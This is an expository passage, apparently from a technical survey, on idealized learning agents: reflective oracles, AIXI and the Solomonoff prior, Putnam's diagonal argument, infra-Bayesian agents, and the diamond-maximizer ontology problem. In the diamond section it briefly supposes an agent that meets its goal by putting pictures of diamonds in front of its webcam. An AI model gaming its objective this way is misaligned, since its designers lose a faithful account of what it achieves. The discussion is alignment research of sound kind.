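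The search for an oracle works similarly. It puts all possible questions in order and makes a table of trial answers to the first k, each rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. It tests the table by running the programs in those questions for k steps, then tries to extend it to the next question. A table that passes for a long time may fail later, and the search then has to change earlier answers.

A builder could stop the search at any point and use the current table, but would have no guarantee about the error. The work also grows enormously with the number of questions. Ten questions allow about 10^30 possible tables, although the search needn't visit them all. The theorem shows that the ideal is not infinitely far beyond what computers can do, which was not known before, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

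### Agents that include themselves in what they predict

In all of this work, a player predicts the others but treats its own choices as coming from outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation in an extension of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a class of such universes with a grain of truth.

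This changes what the agent considers rational. If two agents are similar, one agent's choice is evidence about what the other will do. When two copies of the same AI system play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs given earlier, the standard game-theoretic choice is to defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice as it does will cooperate, because it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

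The copies needn't be perfect. If the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability r, then cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5 × (1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that agents should expect some similarity from the start, because the agents' prior favors universes with short descriptions, and two similar agents can be described more briefly than two different ones.

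Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way. Opponents say the agent should take its copy's move as given, because its own choice doesn't cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view. They prove that their agents converge on what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, which needn't be a Nash equilibrium. In it, each agent acts as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are.

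### One oracle for all players, and unlimited computing

The rules for a reflective oracle leave some answers open, so many oracles satisfy them. The convergence results require all players to use the same one. If two players used different oracles, a strategy computed with one might be impossible to compute with the other, and the grain of truth could disappear.

Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit people who share a culture, or the parts of a single mind. The assumption also seems to bring back some of Nachbar's difficulty. Nachbar concluded that players can learn to predict each other while playing best replies only if their beliefs are partly coordinated before the game begins. A shared oracle provides this coordination by settling in advance how everyone will resolve the questions that the rules leave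 open.

The results also assume that each player has unlimited time and memory to consider every program, update every program's probability and find an exact best reply. Real agents have limited time and memory, so Nachbar's example of strategies with limited memory describes them better. If two trading programs can each remember 100 rounds, and each assumes the same of the other, then each one's best reply needs a longer memory than either has.

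## AIXI: a hypothesis class of all computable environments

Most of the agents so far had short lists of hypotheses: two decks of cards, four kinds of road user, three features of a robot's path. An obvious remedy is to list every possible hypothesis. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff came close to this in 1964 with a prior that gives some probability to every pattern a program can produce. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined this prior with planning to define AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment. No computer can run AIXI, and its designer still has to make choices that can stop it from learning.

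### The Solomonoff prior

If you write a computer program by flipping a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 1/2^L, which is about 1 in 1,000 for a 10-bit program and about 1 in a million for a 20-bit program. The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis a weight of about 1/2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its predictions. The weights can't add up to more than 1 because no program is allowed to be the beginning of a longer one.

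Hypotheses with short programs therefore start with a higher probability, a version of Occam's razor. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the class also covers chance, because a program can use further coin flips as random input. It includes the hypothesis that a deck is 90% red as well as the hypothesis that it is all red.

Suppose the true environment is deterministic and its shortest program is 1,000 bits long. The environment's prior is then 1/2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. The bound for Bayesian mixtures limits the predictor's total log loss to 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is. The predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next symbol a probability of 50% or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

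*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) also gives a limit on the total probability that the predictor assigns to wrong symbols. For a 1,000-bit environment, the limit is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. If the environment involves chance, the same figure limits the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities.

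These bounds don't determine when the errors will occur, and they can be very loose. Suppose every observation is the same 512 × 512 color image of random pixels. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the bound allows about 6.3 million errors, although any reasonable predictor would expect the same image after a few observations. Chernov and colleagues prove a sharper bound that depends on how much remains unknown about the environment after the observations so far. In this example, almost nothing remains unknown after one image, so the sharper bound allows very few further errors.

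### How AIXI chooses its actions

For AIXI, each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. AIXI updates the weights of these programs by Bayes' rule and plans up to a fixed horizon. At each step, it calculates

value of an action = the sum, over every possible observation and reward, of their probability × (the reward + the value of the best next action)

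and takes the action with the highest value. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates the need to plan ahead with an agent that earns a reward only when it wins a game of chess. An agent that considered only the reward for its next move would play very badly.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that limits any attempt to build such a predictor. His target was Rudolf Carnap's program to find formal rules for learning from experience. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version. Take any computable predictor of zeros and ones, and write a sequence as follows:

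1. Run the predictor on the sequence so far to get its probability for a 1.
2. If the probability is above 50%, write a 0. Otherwise, write a 1.
3. Go back to step 1.

For example, suppose the predictor estimates the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2). The estimate begins at 1/2, so the procedure writes a 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the procedure writes a 0, which brings the estimate back to 1/2. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The pattern is simple, but this predictor never gives the next symbol more than a 50% chance.

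A designer could add alternating sequences to the predictor's hypotheses, but the procedure would then produce a different sequence that defeats the new predictor. The sequence is always computable because the procedure is a program only slightly longer than the predictor's. Nachbar's "evil twin" uses the same method against a player in matching pennies.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's predictor learns them all, so it isn't computable, and neither is AIXI, which relies on the same kind of prior.

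Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by enlarging the class. They included hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise toward the true value. The weighted average of all these hypotheses is itself in the class, so the class seems to contain its own best predictor.

But predicting the next symbol requires dividing one such probability by another, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate the result from below. If a program could, a second program could write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 50%, then write a 0 and start again. The predictor would give every inserted 0 a probability below 50%, even though the sequence is computable. Allowing still weaker kinds of computability doesn't help, because a version of the argument applies to each of them.

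AIXI therefore lies outside its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so no hypothesis in its class describes a history that includes its own actions. No hypothesis in the class describes a world that contains a second AIXI either. The reflective oracles that Meulemans and colleagues use remove this gap in computability between the agent and its environments, but only in theory.

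Putnam's procedure defeats computable approximations to AIXI, because any program that stops after a fixed amount of calculation is an ordinary computable predictor. Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor under some choice of programming language. On this view, the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and the designer would do better to think about which inductive bias suits the problem. This criticism of the theory's practical guidance seems right, though a larger hypothesis class can still be worth having.

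### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, so the designer chooses a prior by choosing a language. For prediction, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. If a 500-bit translator can run programs from one language in another, an environment that needs 1,000 bits in the first language needs at most 1,500 in the second, and the predictor makes at most 500 more errors. But the constant can be as large as the designer likes, since for any program, some language makes it extremely short and its rivals extremely long.

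The choice of language matters much more for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a bad language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule of behavior. Suppose the rule is to stay in one room, and rewards range from 0 to 1. They add a "hell" hypothesis, in which the world behaves normally while the agent stays in the room but gives a reward of 0 forever once it leaves. They give this hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and multiply the weights of all the ordinary hypotheses by a small number, say 0.005.

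At the start, the agent is about 99% sure of the hell hypothesis. Leaving the room is worth at most 1% × 1, or 0.01, so the agent stays as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from staying. While it stays, both kinds of hypothesis predict the same observations, so it remains about 99% sure and never collects the evidence that would show it was wrong.

In effect, the new language makes the ordinary programs about eight bits longer. This would cause a pure predictor to make at most about eight extra errors, but it can keep AIXI in the room forever. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, AIXI may keep following a rule that gets only a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half.

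AIXI can behave badly even when the true environment is in its class and has a positive prior, so realizability alone doesn't guarantee good behavior. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn the results of those it doesn't take. The threat of a bad future doesn't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward.

Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, and no sensible designer would choose one, but there is no accepted definition of a natural language. Researchers have tried to rank languages by how easily each can simulate the others, but found that no stable ranking exists. A designer could instead require a short translator to and from a reference language, but would then face the same problem in choosing the reference language.

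Designers can instead force the agent to explore. One modified version of AIXI eventually does almost as well as possible on average in every computable environment, whatever language is used to define its prior. However, it sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, where even the best available action earns little reward. A designer who wants a safe agent may therefore prefer a good prior to more exploration, which brings back the problem of choosing the prior.

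### A fixed boundary between agent and world

AIXI's designer also decides which actions are available, what the agent can observe and what counts as a reward. If its camera software has to record a red six of spades as a six of hearts, AIXI misses the anomaly, as the card program did. The programs AIXI uses as hypotheses only have to predict observations and rewards, so they may contain nothing that corresponds to the objects the designer cares about.

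Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. A real AI system runs on a computer that people, or the system itself, can damage or reprogram.

To remove the boundary, Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which uses a single Solomonoff prior to predict both its actions and its observations. In one very simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. It weights hypotheses by how well they predict actions as well as observations, so a hypothesis with the right rule for rewards can lose weight because it predicts the actions badly.

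The result may matter less than it seems, because an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Some of the probability in the Solomonoff prior also goes to programs that stop producing output. If the agent rescales its predictions to always add up to 1, it does learn every deterministic environment in the class. Whether this also works for stochastic environments is an open question.

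### Models of a world that contains the agent

Demski and Garrabrant make a more general objection to AIXI. To model its world in every detail, an agent inside that world would have to model itself in the same detail. This self-model would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else. They conclude that "an agent can't fit inside its own head", and that AIXI avoids the problem only by being much bigger than the environments it learns about.

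One reply is that a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own complete code without reading it from anywhere. It stores a description of most of itself and uses that description twice, once as instructions and once as text to print. So a system can contain a full description of itself without containing an infinite series of smaller copies. In the same way, a short program might generate a whole world, including an agent that has that program in its memory.

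Compression can't work for every world. An agent with 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2^1000 states, while surroundings of 2,000 bits can be in 2^2000, so at most one in 2^1000 of those states can have its own description in the agent's memory. But the agent only has to describe the world it is in, and a world with simple laws and a simple starting state could have a very short description. So the argument from size doesn't prove that an agent can't hold an exact model of its world.

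Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this reply. They write that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. That isn't enough for Bayes' rule, because an agent that can't calculate what a hypothesis predicts can't tell how well the evidence supports it. The true theory could therefore be among the agent's hypotheses and still be as hard to use as a catch-all.

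Self-reference is a problem even for an agent with plenty of memory. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that hasn't been built yet. The builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so any map the person draws will be wrong, just as every computable predictor is wrong about Putnam's sequence. Time and self-reference therefore seem to be more serious obstacles than storage. Approximate or partial models of the world could still be useful.

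Demski and Garrabrant also defend AIXI against the common criticism that it assumes the world is computable. The bound on log loss holds even if none of AIXI's hypotheses is true, so its predictions are never much worse in total than those of any computable predictor, even on a sequence that no program could produce. The bound requires only that the predictors AIXI is compared with be computable. This is a strong guarantee if people can only ever build computable predictors.

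However, a predictor needs unlimited computing power to achieve it. An agent inside the world could aim for less, such as predicting nearly as well as the best model it has room to run. It would then have to decide which models to keep as its circumstances change.

### Finite agents in an unlimited world

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents of this kind in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They make the agent a finite part of an unlimited world instead of choosing a memory limit. The world must be able to run any program, and each piece of it must change according to the same local rule.

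Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next color depends only on its current color and those of its eight neighbors, yet patterns on the grid can simulate any computer. An agent would be a finite patch of cells with an input, an output and an internal state. A patch with 10 bits of internal state has only 1,024 possible states, so without outside input it has to return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. It therefore can't produce a pattern that repeats only every 2,000 steps. A larger patch can, but for any finite patch there is some longer pattern it can't produce.

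Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such agents, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior)

Here K is again the length of the shortest program, and behavior includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that always outputs 0 scores about zero because its future is simple. An agent whose behavior is random noise also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that keeps repeating a random pattern of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000, because its future is complex but can be predicted from its past.

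The paper proves that the highest interactivity an agent can reach has upper and lower limits that grow with its capacity. The proof of the upper limit assumes the agent generates its behavior by itself. This assumption fits an agent that observes only its own actions, but the proof seems to fail if the world supplies the complexity, since a tiny agent could score 1,000 by copying a random 1,000-bit pattern that its surroundings keep repeating.

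Nobody can compute K in general, so they replace it with prediction error. The agent has a component that predicts its future behavior. The agent's score is the error of a frozen copy of that component minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. Their main theorem is that an agent seeking a high score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it scores lower than it could have.

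The theorem's claim about learning follows almost directly from the definition. If the predicting component stops learning, the two copies make the same errors, and the score is zero. So the theorem describes a goal that rewards continual learning, but it doesn't prove that an agent with some other goal has to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as speculative.

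In the experiments, the agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chooses each new action, and a simple linear model tries to predict future actions. Training rewards the network for actions that the linear model can predict 10 steps ahead if it keeps learning but not if it is frozen.

They compared two kinds of network with up to four layers. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers, so the layers together can do no more than a single layer. The other kind used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero between layers, which lets the network represent far more complicated rules.

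The linear network maintained its interactivity, producing actions that rose and fell in a slowly changing wave. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network improved slightly with more width and a lot with more depth.

The network that could represent more rules therefore did worse, which suggests that the problem was training it, not what it could represent. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that their training method works back through 10 steps of a four-layer network, which is in effect training a 40-layer network. Such training can be unstable, which may explain part of the difference. The linear predictor may also have favored the linear network, since a linear predictor can easily follow waves over short stretches. A test with a nonlinear predictor, or with data from outside the agent, would help show how far the result extends.

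## Infra-Bayesian agents: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent too small to model its whole world may still be able to learn some facts about it. Suppose every second digit in a sequence of zeros and ones is 0, and a process far too complicated for the agent to compute chooses the other digits. Any hypothesis the agent can hold about the whole sequence is false, but "every second digit is 0" is true and useful.

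The AI alignment researchers Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy have developed a theory of learning and decision-making based on such partial hypotheses. They named it infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, published in 2020 under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. The theory assumes a weaker form of realizability, in which the hypothesis class has to contain a true description of some part of the world instead of a full model.

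### Sets of distributions and worst-case choice

A partial hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. It is true if the real probabilities always lie in the set, so several hypotheses can be true at once. The sets are convex, which means they include every mixture of their members.

The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of a set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Instead, the agent values each action by its worst case:

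worst-case value = the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives the action

It then takes the action with the highest worst-case value.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.45. A Bayesian agent whose prior averages 0.5 expects to gain 0.05 and buys the ticket. The worst-case agent calculates 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 and declines. It also refuses to sell the ticket at that price, because the worst case for a seller is 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15. It would also decline a ticket on tails at 0.45, but it would buy the two tickets together, because they cost 0.90 in total and always pay 1.

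Declining a bet that looks favorable makes more sense when someone else chooses the bet. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one, and a player can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet doesn't affect them. Whichever question Omega picks, one answer looks at least 50% likely to him, so betting always seems worth at least 5 cents.

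But Omega foresees Bob's answers, and if he will get at least one question wrong, it asks him one of those. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent allows for every way Omega might choose the question, and refuses to bet.

Worst-case choice also makes a catch-all hypothesis useful for planning. For an object that Uber's software labeled "other", a partial hypothesis could allow movement in any direction at up to walking speed. A worst-case planner would then slow down if any possible path led to a collision, though it would also have more false alarms.

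### Why updating must track the branch not taken

An agent that plans for the worst case can contradict its own plan once it has new information. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. There are two possible environments:

- In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
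- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" is best when the coin lands tails. If the agent also says "tails" when it lands heads, its expected reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" instead, the figures are 1 and 0.25. The better plan is therefore always to say "tails", with a worst case of 0.5. (This leaves out plans that choose at random.)

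Now the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The two words look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

The infra-Bayesian update records the reward expected in the branch that didn't happen. Before the flip, the tails branch contributed 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back gives "heads" a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0.5, as in the original plan.

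Each member of the set therefore needs a constant as well as a probability distribution. After an observation, the agent removes the outcomes that didn't occur, adds their expected reward to the constant, and rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, the constant is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Regret when an adversary fills in the rest

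The theory's learning guarantees concern regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of some standard. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), the standard is the highest reward that a true hypothesis guarantees:

regret = number of rounds × the best worst-case value under the hypothesis − the agent's expected total reward

An adversary may choose any probabilities the hypothesis allows, and may change them in response to the agent's past actions.

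Suppose there are two slot machines and two hypotheses. Under the first, the left machine pays at least 0.6 per round on average, and the right machine's payouts are unrestricted. Under the second, the machines' roles are swapped. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true could earn at least 0.6 per round on average. The adversary can make the wrong machine look attractive only by having it pay out.

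Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds that grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T, for two kinds of problem. One is robust linear bandits, in which linear equations determine the possible average outcomes of each action. The other is tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps and have a finite number of states and actions. An earlier bound for such tasks grew with T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, over a million rounds the earlier bound on total regret is 10,000 and the new one is 1,000.

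Their algorithm for finite classes resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market's odds are the agent's predictions. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit until its wealth exceeded that fixed total, which is impossible. So the predictions must come to agree with every true hypothesis, even though none of them describes the whole world. The limit on the total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, much as in Bayesian learning.

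### What a computer can learn efficiently

Appel and Kosoy's bounds don't cover computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) addresses it for a simpler class of problems. Each action is a point in a ball, like the settings of several dials, and each outcome is a point in another ball, like a list of measurements. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the settings to the average measurements. For example, it might fix the average of the first measurement and leave the second to the adversary.

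For this class, subject to a technical condition on the equations, there is an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T and whose running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and outcome it thinks possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner is initially optimistic about what the adversary can do. The learner repeats the most promising action until the average outcome is too far from the ellipsoid, then stretches the ellipsoid and chooses again. The number of times it has to do this grows only with the logarithm of T. The learner may never discover everything the adversary could do, but it doesn't need to know about moves the adversary never makes.

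An earlier version repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds, which gave regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the researchers' notes to improve this to √T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which choosing is easy but learning is hard. So partial hypotheses aren't necessarily easier to compute with than full ones, even if they are easier to state.

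### The first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. In a useful check on the software, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits (choices between two slot machines) when given a single ordinary prior.

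They then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 can change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always picks the second arm because its worst case is better. Each comparison agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some picked the first arm. The infra-Bayesian agent can fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per step (0.7 − 0.4), while an agent that always picks the first arm can fall short by 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3).

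These were weak comparisons. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm. The test shows that some priors lead to bad choices, but not that choosing by the worst case works better than using a sensible prior.

Another test involved learning. One arm pays 1 with a 70% chance and the other with a 30% chance, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky. These are the results for agents that always take the action that currently looks best:

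| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with a very wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's.

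The Bayesian agent didn't need an accurate prior to be cautious, though. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 points on average, while avoiding that arm in a safe world loses 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%, because 0.04 × 9.6 equals 0.96 × 0.4. So a prior of 50% would also have led to caution. The worst-case rule has the advantage that nobody has to choose a prior.

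The last test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. One box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(11 − 10α), so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 55%. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy.

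However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that calculated each policy's average payoff in this way would make the same choice. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introduction to the theory, covers versions in which the agent faces the problem repeatedly and can learn.

In all of these problems, the agent chooses between two actions, its choices don't change the state of the world, and there are only a few possible outcomes. Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended their approach to decisions with several steps, continuous states or large hypothesis classes.

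### A true hypothesis must still be on the list

A designer can ensure that the class contains a true hypothesis by including one that allows anything to happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward. For a better guarantee, the agent needs a narrower hypothesis that is also true, and someone has to include it in the class.

Gelb describes a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. Suppose each of an agent's partial hypotheses sets a minimum number of heads in every 100 flips, or every 1,000. The runs of tails keep getting longer, so all of these hypotheses eventually fail, even though the pattern can be described in one sentence.

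Defenders of the theory reply that full hypotheses are in a worse position. One argues in the discussion of Gelb's essay that any class of hypotheses people can specify and a machine can learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. Appel and Kosoy similarly argue that partial models may be much easier to specify and learn in a complex environment. For example, a robot could use fixed probabilities for how objects move and leave open much of what people will do. These arguments give a good reason to prefer partial hypotheses, but they don't show that any particular list contains a useful one.

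The guarantee also concerns total reward, so the agent may never learn the rule that a true hypothesis describes. Suppose an agent earns a point for each digit it guesses correctly in a sequence with a 0 in every second place. An adversary who foresees the agent's guesses could make those about the other digits wrong, so the rule guarantees only half the points. If the other digits all turn out to be 1, an agent that always guesses 1 earns half the points and so has no regret by this standard, although it misses every 0. The guarantee will be less reassuring to people who want to know what an agent has learned than to those who care only about reward.

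### How cautious worst-case choice has to be

The high regret in safe worlds shows how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious. In the test with changing chances, the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive in order to give lower rewards once the agent switches.

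That agent had only one hypothesis about the arms, so it had nothing to learn. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis must do about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis provides. Suppose the designer added a true hypothesis that the first arm always has at least a 60% chance of giving a reward. A learner that met their regret bound would then eventually earn close to 0.6 per step. Diffractor and Vanessa also note that an agent does better than its guarantee when no adversary is present. So how cautious the agent remains depends largely on which hypotheses the designer includes.

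An agent must still try the first arm to learn the more favorable hypothesis. The regret bounds suit bandits and tasks that restart, where the agent can recover from a bad trial. They offer little protection if a single trial could be fatal.

### The designer still chooses the form

Infra-Bayesian agents can leave a question open only if their hypotheses can express it. In Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm, the agent can learn only linear equations relating its action to the average outcome. Gelb's introduction describes a more flexible approach, in which an agent groups detailed states into coarser ones and leaves open what happens within each group. The agent can then have performance guarantees for the detailed world without modeling all of it, but someone has to choose the groups.

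The regret bounds also assume that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and observation. An infra-Bayesian card program could assume nothing about the dealer's behavior and still refuse bad bets, but like AIXI, it would miss any anomaly that its camera software failed to record.

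## The diamond maximizer: finding a goal's objects in a new ontology

Many goals, unlike the rewards in the infra-Bayesian regret bounds, concern things an agent can't observe directly, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. An agent with such a goal has to find the diamond itself, not just a camera image of it, in its own model of the world. If the model changes, or if it came from training rather than a designer, the agent may predict very well and still have no way to apply its goal.

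Arbital's encyclopedia article on AI alignment, *Ontology identification problem*, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A designer with unlimited computing power tries to build an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is easy to define compared with human values. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the designer may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or how the agent's model represents them.

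### Classical atoms in a quantum world

Suppose the designer lives in 1900 and knows about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's hypothesis class contains simulated universes of classical atoms, with rules that fit everything the designer has observed. Each simulated atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The agent measures diamond by counting the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. It updates by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected count.

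The real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so no hypothesis in the agent's class describes it directly. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, a person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, but the agent has no hypotheses about protons. Arbital argues that the simplest atomic universe to fit the evidence would contain an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to guess what it would do in ours.

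This failure is unusual because the agent's predictions can be excellent. The monopolist with the wrong demand curve could have found the error by comparing sales at each price. Here the imaginary computer reproduces the evidence, so checking the agent's predictions might not reveal the error.

Adding quantum universes to the class doesn't solve the problem, because they contain no type-6 objects to count. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in a quantum universe, where every action scores zero, and gives a 0.1% probability to the universe with the computer. If one action would produce 1,000 units of diamond there and another would produce 500, their expected values are 1 and 0.5, so the agent's choice depends only on the 0.1% hypothesis. As Arbital points out, giving quantum universes a constant utility has the same effect on behavior as giving them a probability of zero.

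A designer today could write the goal in terms of quantum fields, but physicists may yet discover something underneath them.

### A hypothesis class of all programs

The designer could instead let the agent consider all programs up to some length and running time, as a bounded version of AIXI does. The class would then include programs that predict the webcam without positing a giant computer made of atoms. But the designer knows the meaning only of the programs' output. Even if a program contained a detailed model of every atom in the room, there would be no general rule for finding the carbon in it.

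In an extreme example from Arbital, a program might predict the webcam by simulating a different universe, in which an advanced civilization evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. Counting diamonds would then require locating that civilization, decoding its thoughts and finding its concept of diamond.

If the designer defines the goal by the output, for example as seeing pictures of diamonds, the agent can succeed by putting pictures in front of its webcam. As a compromise, the designer could write hypotheses in a language that is very general but easier to inspect, such as networks of causes and effects. The goal could then refer to "whatever causes pictures of diamonds". This fails if the best network simulates some other program, because the diamond is hidden inside that program.

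An agent with limited computing power would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics. It would describe the world at several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and could change how it represents diamonds whenever it found a more efficient way.

Matching old concepts to new ones can also require a value judgment. Once an agent knows about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons but forms the same bonds. The original goal doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person after learning which brain parts it shares with humans. The agent could ask its programmers, but first it would have to find them in its new model.

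### De Blanc's map between two models

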